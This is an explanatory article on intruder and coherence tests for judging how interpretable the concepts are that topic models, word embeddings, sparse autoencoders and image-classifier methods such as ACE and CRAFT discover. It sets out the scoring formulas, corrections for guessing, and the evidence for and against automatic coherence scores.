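# Intruder and coherence tests for concepts discovered in neural networks

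## How an intruder test works

An intruder test checks whether people can recognise a theme in a group of items. A rater sees several members of the group mixed with one item from outside it, and tries to pick the outsider. Most people who see the words dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow pick apple, since the other five are animals. They mostly guess when the words are car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire, which share no obvious theme. Both lists come from *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009), which introduced the test to grade lists of words that a statistical program had extracted from newspaper and encyclopedia articles. Researchers now run the same kind of test on neural networks, using groups of images or text snippets that all activate the same part of the network.

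### From an input to an activation

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. It receives an image as pixel values and text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a list of numbers for each token. A neuron in the next layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights set during training and adds up the products. In the image network that *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines, the neuron then replaces any negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. The neuron "fires" when its activation is above zero, or above a threshold the researcher sets.

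Researchers can inspect all of these numbers. For example, they can feed in a million images, record one neuron's activation on each, and look at the images that activated it most. They can do the same for a channel (the neurons in an image network that together apply one filter at every position in the image) or for a combination of neurons. "Unit" is the general word for anything in a network whose activation researchers can record and test this way.

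Often the top-ranked examples make no sense as a group. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They looked for a subtle property that all three share and found none. Instead, images synthesised to activate the neuron show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. In *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, the AI company Anthropic reports a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

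The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues set out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). On this account, a network stores each pattern it has learned as a direction, which is a fixed combination of activations across a whole layer, such as a lot of neuron 3 and a little of neuron 90. A layer of 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more if they may overlap slightly. Overlap causes interference, since one pattern's presence looks like a faint trace of several others, but the interference is low if any given input contains only a few of the patterns. Each neuron then takes part in many directions. Superposition may not be the full explanation, because neurons also become polysemantic when the directions don't overlap at all but fail to line up with individual neurons, as Shi, Li and colleagues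 point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). In both cases, directions seem a better place to search for recognisable patterns than single neurons.

### Candidate concepts without labels

A person can search for a concept in a network by naming it, collecting examples by hand, and testing whether anything in the network corresponds to it. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) objected in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* that this finds only what somebody thought to look for. An algorithm can instead use the network's activations to propose groups of examples.

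Their own method does this by clustering. It cuts photographs of one class, such as police vans, into patches at several resolutions, feeds every patch through the network, groups patches with similar activations, and discards those far from the rest of their group. Each remaining cluster, such as one of tyres, is a candidate concept. Factorisation is a closely related method. It stacks the activations of *n* inputs into a table *A*, with one row per input, and looks for two tables *Z* and *D* whose product approximates *A* (*A* ≈ *ZD*). The rows of *D* are concept directions, and each row of *Z* records how much of every concept one input contains. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) writes the common methods as this problem under different constraints: clustering allows each input only one concept, principal component analysis requires the directions to be at right angles, and non-negative factorisation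 forbids negative entries in *Z* and *D*.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that solves a version of the same problem with a much larger dictionary of directions. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give the basic design. An encoder turns a layer's activation vector **z** into a longer vector **h** with no negative entries, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation **ẑ** by adding up dictionary directions in the amounts that **h** specifies. Training minimises

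‖**z** − **ẑ**‖² + α‖**h**‖₁

where the left-hand term is the error of the reconstruction, and the right-hand term is a penalty on the sum of the entries of **h**, which pushes most of them to zero. (A popular variant drops the penalty and simply keeps the *K* largest entries.) Each direction in the dictionary is a feature, and its entry in **h** is the feature's activation. In *Towards monosemanticity*, Anthropic broke a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features this way.

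That formula has no term for meaning. An SAE produces a numbered list of directions, and a researcher can see only which inputs make feature 2,117 fire. Nobody named the feature in advance, so there is no correct label to check an interpretation against. Chang and colleagues had the same problem with the topics in their word lists, and concluded that the evidence had to come from people outside the model.

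People can judge a concept's coherence, the degree to which its examples share a theme that people recognise. Ghorbani and colleagues' definition also requires the examples to differ from those of other concepts. An intruder test checks for both properties, and nobody has to put the theme into words. The more common way to grade a feature is to have a language model write a one-sentence description and then check how well the description predicts when the feature fires. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) object that a bad result may then be the fault of the description or of the prompt that produced it.

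### One trial, step by step

Take an imaginary feature that fires on units of measurement. The designer runs a large collection of text through the language model and the SAE, keeps the passages on which the feature fires, and draws four of them at random. These are the exemplars. The designer then draws one passage on which the feature stays silent, the intruder, and shuffles the five. The rater sees something like this, with the words that set off the feature in bold, and a decoy word in bold in the intruder:

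1. She ran the last **mile** in the rain.
2. The recipe needs forty **grams** of butter.
3. The **committee** met again on Thursday.
4. They laid nine **metres** of pipe before lunch.
5. Doses above five **milligrams** made patients drowsy.

The rater picks the passage that doesn't belong, without knowing what the feature is supposed to be about or how strongly it fired on any passage. An answer of 3 earns one point and any other answer earns none. A rater who picks 3 because they think the theme is "quantities" also gets the point, so a correct answer shows that the rater saw some theme that separates the five passages, but not which theme it was.

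One trial proves little, because a rater who sees no pattern still has a one in five chance of guessing the intruder. The designer therefore repeats the trial with new exemplars and a new intruder. If raters find the intruder in 41 of 50 trials, the feature's score is 82%. Averaging the scores of a random sample of features gives a score for the whole dictionary, which can be used to compare SAEs.

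### What the designer has to choose

Published versions of the test differ in almost every detail of that recipe, and the details move the scores.

The simplest design choice is how many options to show the rater. Chang and colleagues showed six words, Ghorbani and colleagues six images, and Paulo and Belrose five texts. With more options, the rater is less likely to guess correctly by chance but has more to examine.

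The source of the intruder matters more. Chang and colleagues chose words that were improbable in the topic under test but probable in another topic, so that nobody would pick out the intruder merely because it was rare. Paulo and Belrose likewise draw intruders from texts on which other features fire. A harder trial for the measurement feature could use "forty soldiers", which has a number but no unit. The intruder may also activate the feature under test. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports intruder trials on a network that predicts protein structures. The feature under test fired somewhere inside the intruder in 5.8% of those trials, though this barely changed the overall accuracy.

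Exemplars can come from the strongest activations or from the whole range. Paulo and Belrose sort a feature's activations into ten bands of equal size and draw all four exemplars in a trial from the same band, which lets them score weak and strong responses separately.

Highlighting helps the rater find the one word that matters in a long passage, but it can also give away the intruder. If only the exemplars carried marks, anyone could spot the intruder without reading it, so the intruder needs fake marks that resemble the real ones. In Jedryszek and Crook's trials, every genuine snippet of protein sequence was centred on the spot where the feature fired most strongly. When the intruder's marks were placed at random, a simple rule that used only the positions of the marks found the intruder 80% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Copying the intruder's marks from another of the feature's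 own snippets reduced the rule's success rate to 20.4%.

The rater may be an expert, a crowd worker or a judge model (a language model used in place of a human rater). A judge model's accuracy can depend on where the intruder appears in the list. The one that Jedryszek and Crook used was right 28% of the time when the intruder came first and 40% when it came last. Shuffling the list keeps this bias from favouring particular features but doesn't remove it. The experimenter also chooses the number of trials. Jedryszek and Crook ran between 24 and 54 per feature, while Paulo and Belrose's human raters mostly completed 10 to 20. If the true success rate for a feature is 64%, an estimate from 20 trials has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

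### Allowing for guesses

A score of 64% with five options and a score of 83% with two are hard to compare as they stand, because guessing alone earns 20% on one test and 50% on the other. The simplest correction supposes that the rater knows the answer on a share *k* of the trials and picks blindly among the *m* options on the rest:

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*

Solving for *k* gives

*k* = (*m* × accuracy − 1)/(*m* − 1)

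The human raters in Paulo and Belrose's study averaged 64%. With five options, that gives a *k* of (5 × 0.64 − 1)/4 = 0.55. For 83% with two options, *k* is (2 × 0.83 − 1)/1 = 0.66. The 19-point gap in the raw scores shrinks to 11 points in *k*.

The formula is an old one from the study of school and medical examinations. Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026) still use it in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification* to simulate candidates on five-option questions. Its weakness is that it assumes a rater either knows the answer or has no idea and is equally likely to pick any option. Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, think most real candidates have partial knowledge and make informed guesses. The same is surely true of raters. Someone who can rule out two of the five passages and guesses among the other three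 will be right a third of the time, and the formula then gives a *k* of 0.17 even though that person never knew the answer. So *k* is useful for putting tests with different numbers of options on one scale, but it should not be treated as a measure of how much the rater understood.

### Precision and recall

Coherence is a property of the examples that a rater sees. Precision and recall describe how a feature behaves over a whole collection of inputs. Suppose someone has gone through 10,000 passages and noted which of them mention a unit of measurement:

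| | Mentions a unit | Mentions none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Feature is silent | 320 | 9,480 | 9,800 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of the feature's firings that are instances of the concept, here 180 out of 200, or 90%. Recall is the share of all instances on which the feature fires, here 180 out of 500, or 36%. Some papers grade the description "fires on units of measurement" instead of the feature, which swaps the two terms, as Jedryszek and Crook note.

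Precision limits the intruder score more than might be expected. At 90% precision, four randomly drawn exemplars all mention a unit in about 66% of trials (0.9⁴). In the remaining trials, at least one exemplar doesn't mention a unit, so even a rater who understands the theme perfectly must guess which of the passages without a unit is the intruder. That rater would score about 82%, ignoring the 3% of silent passages that do mention a unit. Recall has no comparable effect, since the 320 passages that the feature misses never appear as exemplars.

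Researchers disagree about how much a high score shows. Paulo and Belrose count a feature as interpretable if people can tell the texts that activate it from the texts that don't, so they accept finding the intruder as sufficient evidence of a shared meaning. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, instead have raters predict which of two new images activates a unit more strongly, and use their success to measure how well people understand the unit. A more sceptical position is that coherent examples are insufficient evidence whichever task the rater performs, because, as Shi and colleagues observe, the network need not use a feature that people can describe well.

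## The case for intruder tests from topic models

The idea that finding the intruder is enough evidence of a shared meaning comes from research on topic models and was later applied to neural networks. Topic models are programs that look for themes in a large collection of documents without anyone naming the themes beforehand. A topic model treats each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a list that gives every word in the vocabulary a probability. It assumes that each word in a document is produced by picking a topic from the document's mixture and then a word from that topic. Fitting the model means searching for the topics and mixtures that make the real documents probable. In a fifty-topic model that Chang and colleagues fitted to *New York Times* articles, one topic's most probable words include computer, technology, system and service, and another's include play, film,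 movie and theater.

People use topics to browse and summarise archives, so it matters whether the topics make sense to them. But before 2009, developers often compared topic models by held-out likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to documents it was not fitted on. Chang and colleagues objected that this measure evaluates a model's predictions and ignores its topics. In most papers, researchers either printed some example topics as evidence that their topics were meaningful or simply asserted that they were.

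### Two intrusion tasks

Word intrusion is the test that opened the previous section, with a topic's five most probable words and one intruder. Chang and colleagues call the topic's score its model precision:

MP = (1/*S*) Σₛ **1**(*i*ₛ = *ω*)

Here *S* is the number of raters, *i*ₛ is the word that rater *s* picked, *ω* is the intruder, and **1**(·) equals one when the two match and zero otherwise. The formula gives the share of raters who found the intruder. Random guessing would find it about 17% of the time.

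A score near zero can mean that the raters agreed on a wrong answer. One topic included the words committee, legislation, proposal, republican and taxis. Seven of the eight raters picked taxis as the intruder, but it was one of the topic's own top words. They had recognised a political theme and noticed that the model had put a stray word in it.

A second task, topic intrusion, checks whether the model has assigned sensible topics to a document. The rater reads the document's title and first few sentences, then sees four topics, each shown as its eight most probable words. Three are the topics with the largest shares of the document according to the model. The other is the intruder, drawn at random from topics with a low share. The score is the topic log odds:

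TLO = (1/*S*) Σₛ [log *θ*(*j*\*) − log *θ*(*j*ₛ)]

where *θ*(*j*) is the share of the document that the model gives to topic *j*, *j*\* is the intruder and *j*ₛ is the topic that rater *s* picked. A rater who finds the intruder adds zero to the sum, which is the best possible result. A rater who instead picks a topic with a 20% share, when the intruder's share is 1%, adds log(0.01/0.20), or about −3.0. Mistakes therefore cost more when the model was more confident that the topic belonged. The Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, had a high score. The article on books, which ranges over history, science and commerce, scored near the bottom.

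A model that spreads its probability almost evenly over all topics scores well on this formula however often the raters are wrong. *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (2017) repeated the task on 200 documents with five topic models, one of which spread its probability this way. If the intruder has a share of 1.0% and the other topics have 1.1%, a wrong pick lowers the score by only about 0.1.

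### Better predictions, less recognisable topics

Chang and colleagues ran both tasks on 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. They removed proper nouns because workers in early trials had needed too much encyclopedic knowledge to deal with them. They fitted three kinds of model to each collection, with 50, 100 and 150 topics. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing fits each document's mixture of topics separately. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) assumes that all the mixtures come from one distribution, in which the topics vary almost independently. The correlated topic model also allows for topics that tend to occur together. Eight workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk website did each batch of ten trials, for 7 to 15 cents a batch.

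The correlated model usually made the best predictions. With 150 topics on Wikipedia and a vocabulary of 15,273 words, it ranked the words that occurred in the held-out articles 852nd on average, compared with 930th for LDA. But raters found the intruder least often in its topics, and in most cases they found it most often in LDA's. Across the models, higher held-out likelihood went with lower model precision.

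That is good evidence against using likelihood as a stand-in for human understanding, but weaker evidence that the correlated model's topics were bad. Chang and colleagues point out that the intruder for one of its topics may come from a closely correlated topic, which makes the intruder harder to spot.

### A task in place of an opinion

The argument for planting an intruder is that it replaces a rater's opinion with a task the rater either passes or fails. Asking people whether each list makes sense would be simpler, but they would have to decide how much sense is enough, and two people who see the same theme may still give it different marks. In an intruder trial, the designer knows the right answer. The argument also assumes that only a shared theme can make the intruder stand out. To limit other cues, the designer chooses an intruder that is prominent in another topic, so that it isn't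 conspicuously rare, puts the words in random order, and tells raters to go by meaning and ignore spelling and grammar.

Opinions about which lists make sense are more consistent than this argument suggests, and people given clear guidelines largely agree. In *Automatic Evaluation of Topic Coherence* (Newman, Lau and colleagues, 2010), nine people rated 237 LDA topics, learned from news articles and books, on a three-point scale from "useless" to "useful". The guidelines asked whether they could easily think of a short label for the topic, or imagine using it to search for documents. All nine gave the top score to a topic beginning "space, earth, moon, science" and the lowest to one beginning "king, bond, berry, bill". The rank correlation between one rater's scores and the median of the others' averaged 0.79 for news and 0.82 for books.

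In *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014) compared ratings with intruder tests by collecting three-point ratings for the topics that Chang and colleagues had used. When they averaged the scores of all the topics in each model, ratings and intruder scores correlated at 0.90 for Wikipedia and 0.92 for news. For individual topics, the correlations fell to 0.67 and 0.64. Either method could therefore be used to compare whole models, but the two would often give different answers about whether to trust a particular topic.

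Lau and colleagues looked at topics on which the two methods disagreed, with both scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Words shown in the intruder trial | Rating | Intruder score |
|---|---|---|
| business, company, corporation, cluster, loch, shareholder | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| census, ethnic, female, male, population, village | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| choice, count, give, i.e., simply, unionist | 0.14 | 1.00 |

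In the business topic, raters tended to pick "loch" as the intruder, although it was one of the topic's own words. One stray word like this hardly affects a rating of the whole list, but it can make raters miss the real intruder. Raters did badly on the census topic because its intruder, "village", happened to fit the theme.

The list with "unionist" is more damaging to the argument for the test. People who rated the topic saw almost no theme in it, yet people who took the intruder trial found the intruder every time. "Unionist" has a specific political meaning, while the other words are vague and could appear in any text. An intruder can therefore stand out even when the other words have little to do with one another, perhaps just because it is very different from them.

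Other evidence suggests that the test usually responds to recognisable themes. In *Interactive Topic Modeling with Anchor Words* (2019), users helped to shape some of the topics, and a program found others unaided. People detected more intruders in the user-shaped topics, even when someone else had shaped them. The users were presumably steering towards themes that people in general can recognise, so this result is what one would expect if the score tracks such themes.

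### Replacing the raters

Having several people examine every topic is slow, so Lau and colleagues automated the test. Their program measures how strongly each of the six words is associated with the other five in a large reference collection, such as 3.3 million Wikipedia articles. A ranking algorithm then learns which pattern of associations identifies an intruder. It needs no human answers because the designers already know which words are intruders. The program's scores, averaged over whole models, correlated with human scores at 0.95 for Wikipedia and 0.91 for news when the reference articles came from the same source as the topics. For single topics, the correlations were only 0.55 to 0.65, compared with about 0.75 between two halves of a group of human raters.

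A cheaper method skips the trial and scores the topic's own words. Newman and colleagues counted how often two words occur close together in Wikipedia, within a window of ten words, and compared this with what chance would produce. The result correlated with people's ratings at 0.78 for news and 0.74 for books. A later version, normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), corrects a bias towards rare words:

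NPMI(*a*, *b*) = log[*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))] / −log *P*(*a*, *b*)

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that both words appear in the same window. Suppose each word appears in 1% of windows and both appear in 0.1%. They then occur together ten times as often as chance predicts, and their NPMI is log 10 / log 1,000, or 0.33. Words that occur together only as often as chance predicts get 0, and words that never occur apart get 1. Combining the values for all pairs of top words gives a coherence score for the topic.

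Lau and colleagues found that NPMI correlated with topics' average human ratings at 0.64 for Wikipedia and 0.74 for news. The corresponding correlations between a single rater and the average of the other raters were 0.62 and 0.63. These results made it reasonable to ask whether developers still needed human raters.

Chatbots offer another replacement. *Contextualized Topic Coherence Metrics* (2023) gives a chatbot a topic's word list and asks it to name the topic in one word and list every intruder. If it flags two words out of ten, the topic scores 0.8. This is still called an intruder test, but nobody has planted a word, so it loses the original test's main advantage, a known answer to check the chatbot against. The score is the chatbot's opinion of how many of the words belong, so it is closer to a rating than to the original task.

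### From topics to the dimensions of word embeddings

Researchers then applied intruder tests to word embeddings, which are much closer to the representations inside a neural network. A word embedding stores each word as a list of numbers, often 300, so that words with similar uses get similar lists. Each position in the list is a dimension. A dimension ranks words by value, just as a topic ranks them by probability, so a researcher can check whether the top-ranked words have anything in common, and often they don't. In GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, the top words on one dimension where "internet" has an extreme value are "nhl", "writer", "writers", "drama" and "soccer".

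Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, tried to fix this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), several years before researchers applied SAEs to large language models. The autoencoder converts each 300-number embedding into 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1. As with later SAEs, training penalises errors in reconstructing the original embedding. It also penalises dimensions whose average activation is too high. A third penalty, *Z*(1 − *Z*) for each activation *Z*, pushes activations towards exactly 0 or 1. In the new embeddings, one of the top dimensions for *internet* has *wireless*, *telephone*, *cellular*, *cable* and *broadband* as its leading words.

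Subramanian and colleagues chose their settings using an automatic coherence score from Lau and colleagues' study. They had to cap the reconstruction error, because the settings with the most coherent dimensions reconstructed the original embeddings poorly and did worse on practical language tasks. They based their conclusion, that the new dimensions were much easier to interpret than the original ones, on a large crowdsourced intruder test rather than on the automatic score. This was sensible, because a score used for tuning is no longer independent evidence of success.

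The test needs only a small change to work on embeddings. A dimension gives each word a value rather than a probability, so the designer has to define an unsuitable word by its rank. *SEMIE* (2021) combines four top-ranked words from a dimension with an intruder that ranks in the bottom half of that dimension but in the top 10% of at least one other. In the trial "hyundai, crumbled, spectra, suzuki, kia", the intruder is "crumbled" (the Spectra was a Kia model). Three judges answered each of 1,800 such trials.

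*From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) describes word intrusion as the de facto test of whether embeddings are interpretable. It also changes the answer format: raters mark each word with a minus, a plus or a plus-minus sign, so they can record hesitation or show that all or none of the words seemed to belong together. On 200 sampled dimensions, SPINE and a rival method with 4,708 dimensions scored about the same.

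### Automatic scores against human raters

Meanwhile, developers of topic models had largely stopped asking people to evaluate them. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, surveyed forty papers on topic models built with neural networks. All forty claimed more coherent topics than earlier models, but none included a systematic human evaluation. The papers relied on automatic scores, which researchers had checked against human judgments only for older kinds of model.

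Hoyle and colleagues compared LDA with two neural models, D-VAE and ETM, on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles. They tried 164 combinations of settings for each model and kept the one with the highest NPMI. Crowd workers then judged topics from fifty-topic versions of each model. Some rated lists of ten words on a three-point scale, and others looked for an intruder mixed in with five of the topic's top ten words.

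D-VAE clearly had the highest NPMI scores. On Wikipedia its topics averaged 0.256, against 0.156 for LDA. The models' average human scores were much closer together, between 70% and 80% on the intruder task and between 2.5 and 2.8 on the rating scale. D-VAE did better on the intruder task, while LDA did better on ratings. For individual topics, the rank correlation between NPMI and the intruder score was never above 0.43.

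Hoyle and colleagues tested how often an automatic score would mislead a developer. They repeatedly drew two random sets of fifty topics and treated them as the output of competing models. Depending on the score and the task, the human results showed no meaningful corresponding difference in 19% to 48% of the cases where the automatic score showed a significant one.

Defenders of automatic scores can find several replies in the same data. Some of the gap arose because D-VAE produced specialised topics whose words many raters didn't know. In other topics, raters knew the words but missed what connected them. One *New York Times* topic consisted of bedroom, room, bath, taxes, year, market, listed, kitchen, broker and weeks. Only 23% of raters found its intruder, barely more than chance, although the words plainly come from property listings. NPMI gave this topic a high score, which looks more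 trustworthy than the raters' result. Different models also came first in the two human tasks, so there was no single human verdict for an automatic score to match.

These replies have limits. Even after Hoyle and colleagues dropped the raters who didn't know the words, about one in six of the differences found by the best automatic score was spurious. An automatic score is still an easy way to discard bad settings, but it is a poor way to decide which of two good models people will find easier to understand.

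### A specialised collection and a word-mixing task

Most of this evidence comes from news and encyclopedia articles. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) instead used 16,917 articles from eight philosophy of science journals. They fitted six kinds of topic model, each with about 10, 25 and 50 topics, and paid ten philosophy students to judge them. Five of the students did 330 intruder trials, each with a topic's top four words and one intruder. The intruder was chosen by the rule in *SEMIE*, but it also had to be about as common as the topic's own words.

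Prouteau and colleagues used an automatic score called C_V, which compares each top word's pattern of associations with the combined pattern of all the top words. Topics from a method called Top2Vec had the highest C_V (0.72 to 0.80), but the students found only 69% of their intruders, the worst result of the six. The students did best on topics from BERTopic, finding 90% of the intruders, although these topics had the second-lowest C_V (0.52 to 0.62).

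Differences in trial difficulty don't seem to explain this result. Intruders that were closer in meaning to the topic's words were slightly harder to find, with a correlation of −0.145 between similarity and accuracy. But Top2Vec's intruders were, if anything, easier than most, and adjusting for similarity left the ranking unchanged. The confidence intervals are wide, so the exact order of the six methods is uncertain.

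Prouteau and colleagues' result counts against C_V as they calculated it, but a better automatic score may still be possible. Their choice of reference collection may have affected the result. They calculated C_V from the philosophy articles themselves, whereas Hoyle and colleagues had found that scores based on word counts from Wikipedia often matched human judgements best, even for topics learned from newspaper articles. Prouteau and colleagues suggest basing future scores on embeddings trained on much broader text.

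The intruder test does not penalise a model for producing several topics that are clear but nearly identical. The usual automatic check for this repetition is diversity, which is the number of different words in all the topics' top-ten lists divided by the total number of places in those lists. Prouteau and colleagues also added a human equivalent called topic word mixing. The rater sees eight words and says whether they come from one topic or two. In half the trials they are one topic's top eight words, and in the other half they are the top four words from each of two similar topics. Four of the eight words are in bold, and in a mixed trial these all come from the same topic, so the rater only has to judge whether the bold and plain words belong together.

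The other five students did 467 of these trials. Top2Vec, which had done worst on intruders, did best here, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.80. That fits its diversity of 0.98 to 1.00, since its topics share almost no top words. The students' agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.27, compared with 0.69 on the intruder task. This is unsurprising, because the designers had deliberately paired the most similar topics. A low mixing score is also harder to interpret than a low intruder score, because it may mean either that two topics overlap or that a single topic is so incoherent that its words look like a mixture.

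## Intruder tests of concepts found in classifiers

An image classifier is a network that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "zebra" or "police van". Because it has no vocabulary, researchers have to show its concepts as groups of images rather than lists of words. In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues adapted the intruder test to such groups to check whether their clustering method, Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), finds concepts that people recognise.

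With images, raters no longer needed to know unusual words, which had been a problem in tests of topics. But visual cues such as color can reveal the intruder, so a rater can pick out a green patch among five grey ones without knowing what the grey ones have in common.

### How ACE builds a concept

ACE works on one class at a time. Ghorbani and colleagues applied it to Inception-V3, a widely used classifier, for 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each class they took 50 photographs and divided each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. A segment is a patch of neighbouring pixels that look alike. The three scales are meant to capture whole objects, parts such as wheels, and textures such as asphalt.

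They then resized each segment to fill the classifier's input, padded any remaining space with grey, and recorded its activations in one of the later layers. Earlier research had found that people tend to see two images as similar when their activations in the late layers of such a classifier are similar, so the distance between two segments' activations can stand in for a person's judgement of how alike they look. The researchers then used k-means, a standard algorithm, to sort the segments of each class by these distances into 25 clusters, each with a centre.

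The last step removes outliers. Ghorbani and colleagues kept only the 40 segments nearest to each cluster's centre. They also dropped whole clusters that were very small or came from only a few photographs, such as a cluster made of one lawn cut into many pieces. Fifty photographs with 145 segments each give 7,250 segments, and at most 1,000 of them (25 clusters of 40) remain after this step.

### Scores close to 100%

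Thirty people then answered questions that each showed six images, one of them an intruder. After four practice questions, they answered 15 about concepts that ACE had discovered and 15 about hand-labelled concepts from an existing dataset. They found the intruder 99% of the time for the discovered concepts and 97% for the hand-labelled ones.

The hand-labelled concepts are valuable because they show how well people do when the group certainly has a theme. But both scores are so close to perfect that the test can barely separate the two kinds of concept. Thirty people answering 15 questions give 450 answers, and the averages correspond to about three wrong answers for ACE and about twelve for the hand-labelled concepts. A difference of roughly nine answers is too small to conclude that ACE's concepts are clearer than ones that people defined themselves.

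The same ceiling prevents the test from ranking ACE against other methods. A method with much tighter groups could beat ACE by one percentage point at most. A somewhat worse method might also score 99%, because a rough sense of the theme is enough to find an intruder that looks very different. Comparing good methods requires trials that people sometimes fail.

In a second experiment, 30 people saw four segments from one concept next to four random segments from photographs of the same class, and chose the more meaningful set. They picked the real concept 95.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They also described their choice in one word, and on average a little over half of them used the same word or a synonym. Since both sets came from the same class, recognizing the class (police vans, for example) would not have been enough to choose between them. But random segments are an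 easy comparison, so the result shows that a cluster has some order, not that it has a single clear theme.

Removing outliers before the test raises the score, because raters see only what is left. Misfits among the exemplars lower the score, as the measurement example in the first section showed. If trimming reduces them from one in ten to one in a hundred, the share of trials in which all five exemplars fit the theme rises from 59% to 95%. *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology* (Sauter, Lodde and colleagues, 2022) describes the same trade-off, in which a concept becomes less coherent as it keeps more segments beyond those nearest its centre.

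Ghorbani and colleagues reasonably defend trimming on the grounds that a segment far from its cluster's centre is either meaningless or belongs to a concept too rare to form its own cluster, such as grass beside a single police van. On that view, trimming is part of finding the concept, and it is fair to test the result. But the 99% then measures only the core of each cluster, and is poor evidence about the thousands of segments that ACE discarded, some of which the classifier may treat much like those in the core.

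Trimming also can't fix a cluster whose centre is in the wrong place. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023) compares ACE with another method and finds that outliers and irrelevant background can disturb the k-means step. In one comparison, ACE's best run produced ten usable concepts on average, only half of them meaningful. The kind of image probably matters too. Sauter and colleagues applied ACE to microscope images of skin tissue and found some of the concepts less intuitive than those from everyday photographs.

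Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that ACE sometimes returns incoherent concepts, although none was among the five most important for any of the 100 classes. They also note that it can return near-duplicates, such as the separate concepts it found for wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces in one class. People could probably spot an intruder from a different scene in any of these three concepts, but a patch of calm water would be hard to spot among patches of wavy water.

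### Intruders from the same class

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023) ran a test much closer to that harder case. Their method, CRAFT, replaces clustering with factorisation, partly because they worried about how much information ACE loses when it removes outliers.

CRAFT starts with the images that the classifier assigns to a class, including any that it gets wrong, since the aim is to explain the classifier and not the labels. It cuts these images into rectangular crops, which avoids the grey padding that can distort ACE's activations. It then applies the non-negative factorisation from the first section to the table **A** of the crops' activations, looking for tables **U** and **W** that minimise

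½‖**A** − **UW**ᵀ‖²

Here **W** holds the concept directions and **U** holds the amount of each concept in each crop. A crop can therefore belong to several concepts, whereas ACE puts each segment in one cluster. For the class "chain saw", the concepts include the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation and jeans.

Some concepts found this way are still mixtures. Layers near a classifier's output represent images of the same class similarly, which helps separate them from other classes but can merge distinct patterns. CRAFT tries to separate these patterns by returning to an earlier layer, where they may still be distinct. It takes the 10% of crops in which the concept is strongest and factorises their activations in that layer. The resulting directions are called sub-concepts.

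To test whether this makes concepts clearer, Fel and colleagues recruited 73 volunteers, 36 who worked in machine learning and 37 who didn't. Each volunteer did 15 trials with concepts and 15 with sub-concepts. Each trial showed five crops, including an intruder from a different concept of the same class. For example, a trial might show four crops of a chain saw's engine and one of its blade.

Volunteers from outside machine learning found 61% of the intruders for concepts and 67% for sub-concepts, while experts found 70% and 75%. The improvement from concepts to sub-concepts was statistically significant only for the non-experts. All four scores are far above the 20% expected from guessing, so most of the groups evidently had something recognisable in common. They are also far enough below 100% that a better method could score noticeably higher.

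A second task compared each sub-concept directly with its parent. Volunteers saw a crop that belonged to both groups and chose the group that suited it better. Non-experts chose the sub-concept about 75% of the time, and experts 76%. This is weaker evidence than the intruder test, because neither answer is wrong and the task records only a preference. A sub-concept is also a narrower selection of similar crops, so almost any sensible way of splitting the parent would produce a group that looks like a closer match, and even splitting by colour alone might do so.

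Raters in tests like these may be using colour to find the intruder. When Fel and colleagues ran CRAFT on a network with random weights, the resulting concepts mostly grouped crops by colour. They did not show those groups to raters, but people might well have found an intruder of a different colour.

### Why 99% and 61% are not comparable

ACE's higher scores don't necessarily mean that it finds much clearer concepts than CRAFT, but the number of options doesn't explain the gap. Correcting for guessing widens it somewhat, with a *k* of 0.99 for ACE and between 0.51 and 0.69 for CRAFT.

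The choice of intruder is a more serious problem. Fel and colleagues always took the intruder from the same class as the other four crops, so it could share their background, lighting and general subject. Ghorbani and colleagues required only that it be conceptually different from the other images. The exemplars also differed. ACE's segments came from the trimmed core of a cluster, and each shows one patch of similar pixels. CRAFT's rectangular crops can include parts of several things. For example, a crop of a dog's nose may also contain an eye, which could be the theme of another concept.

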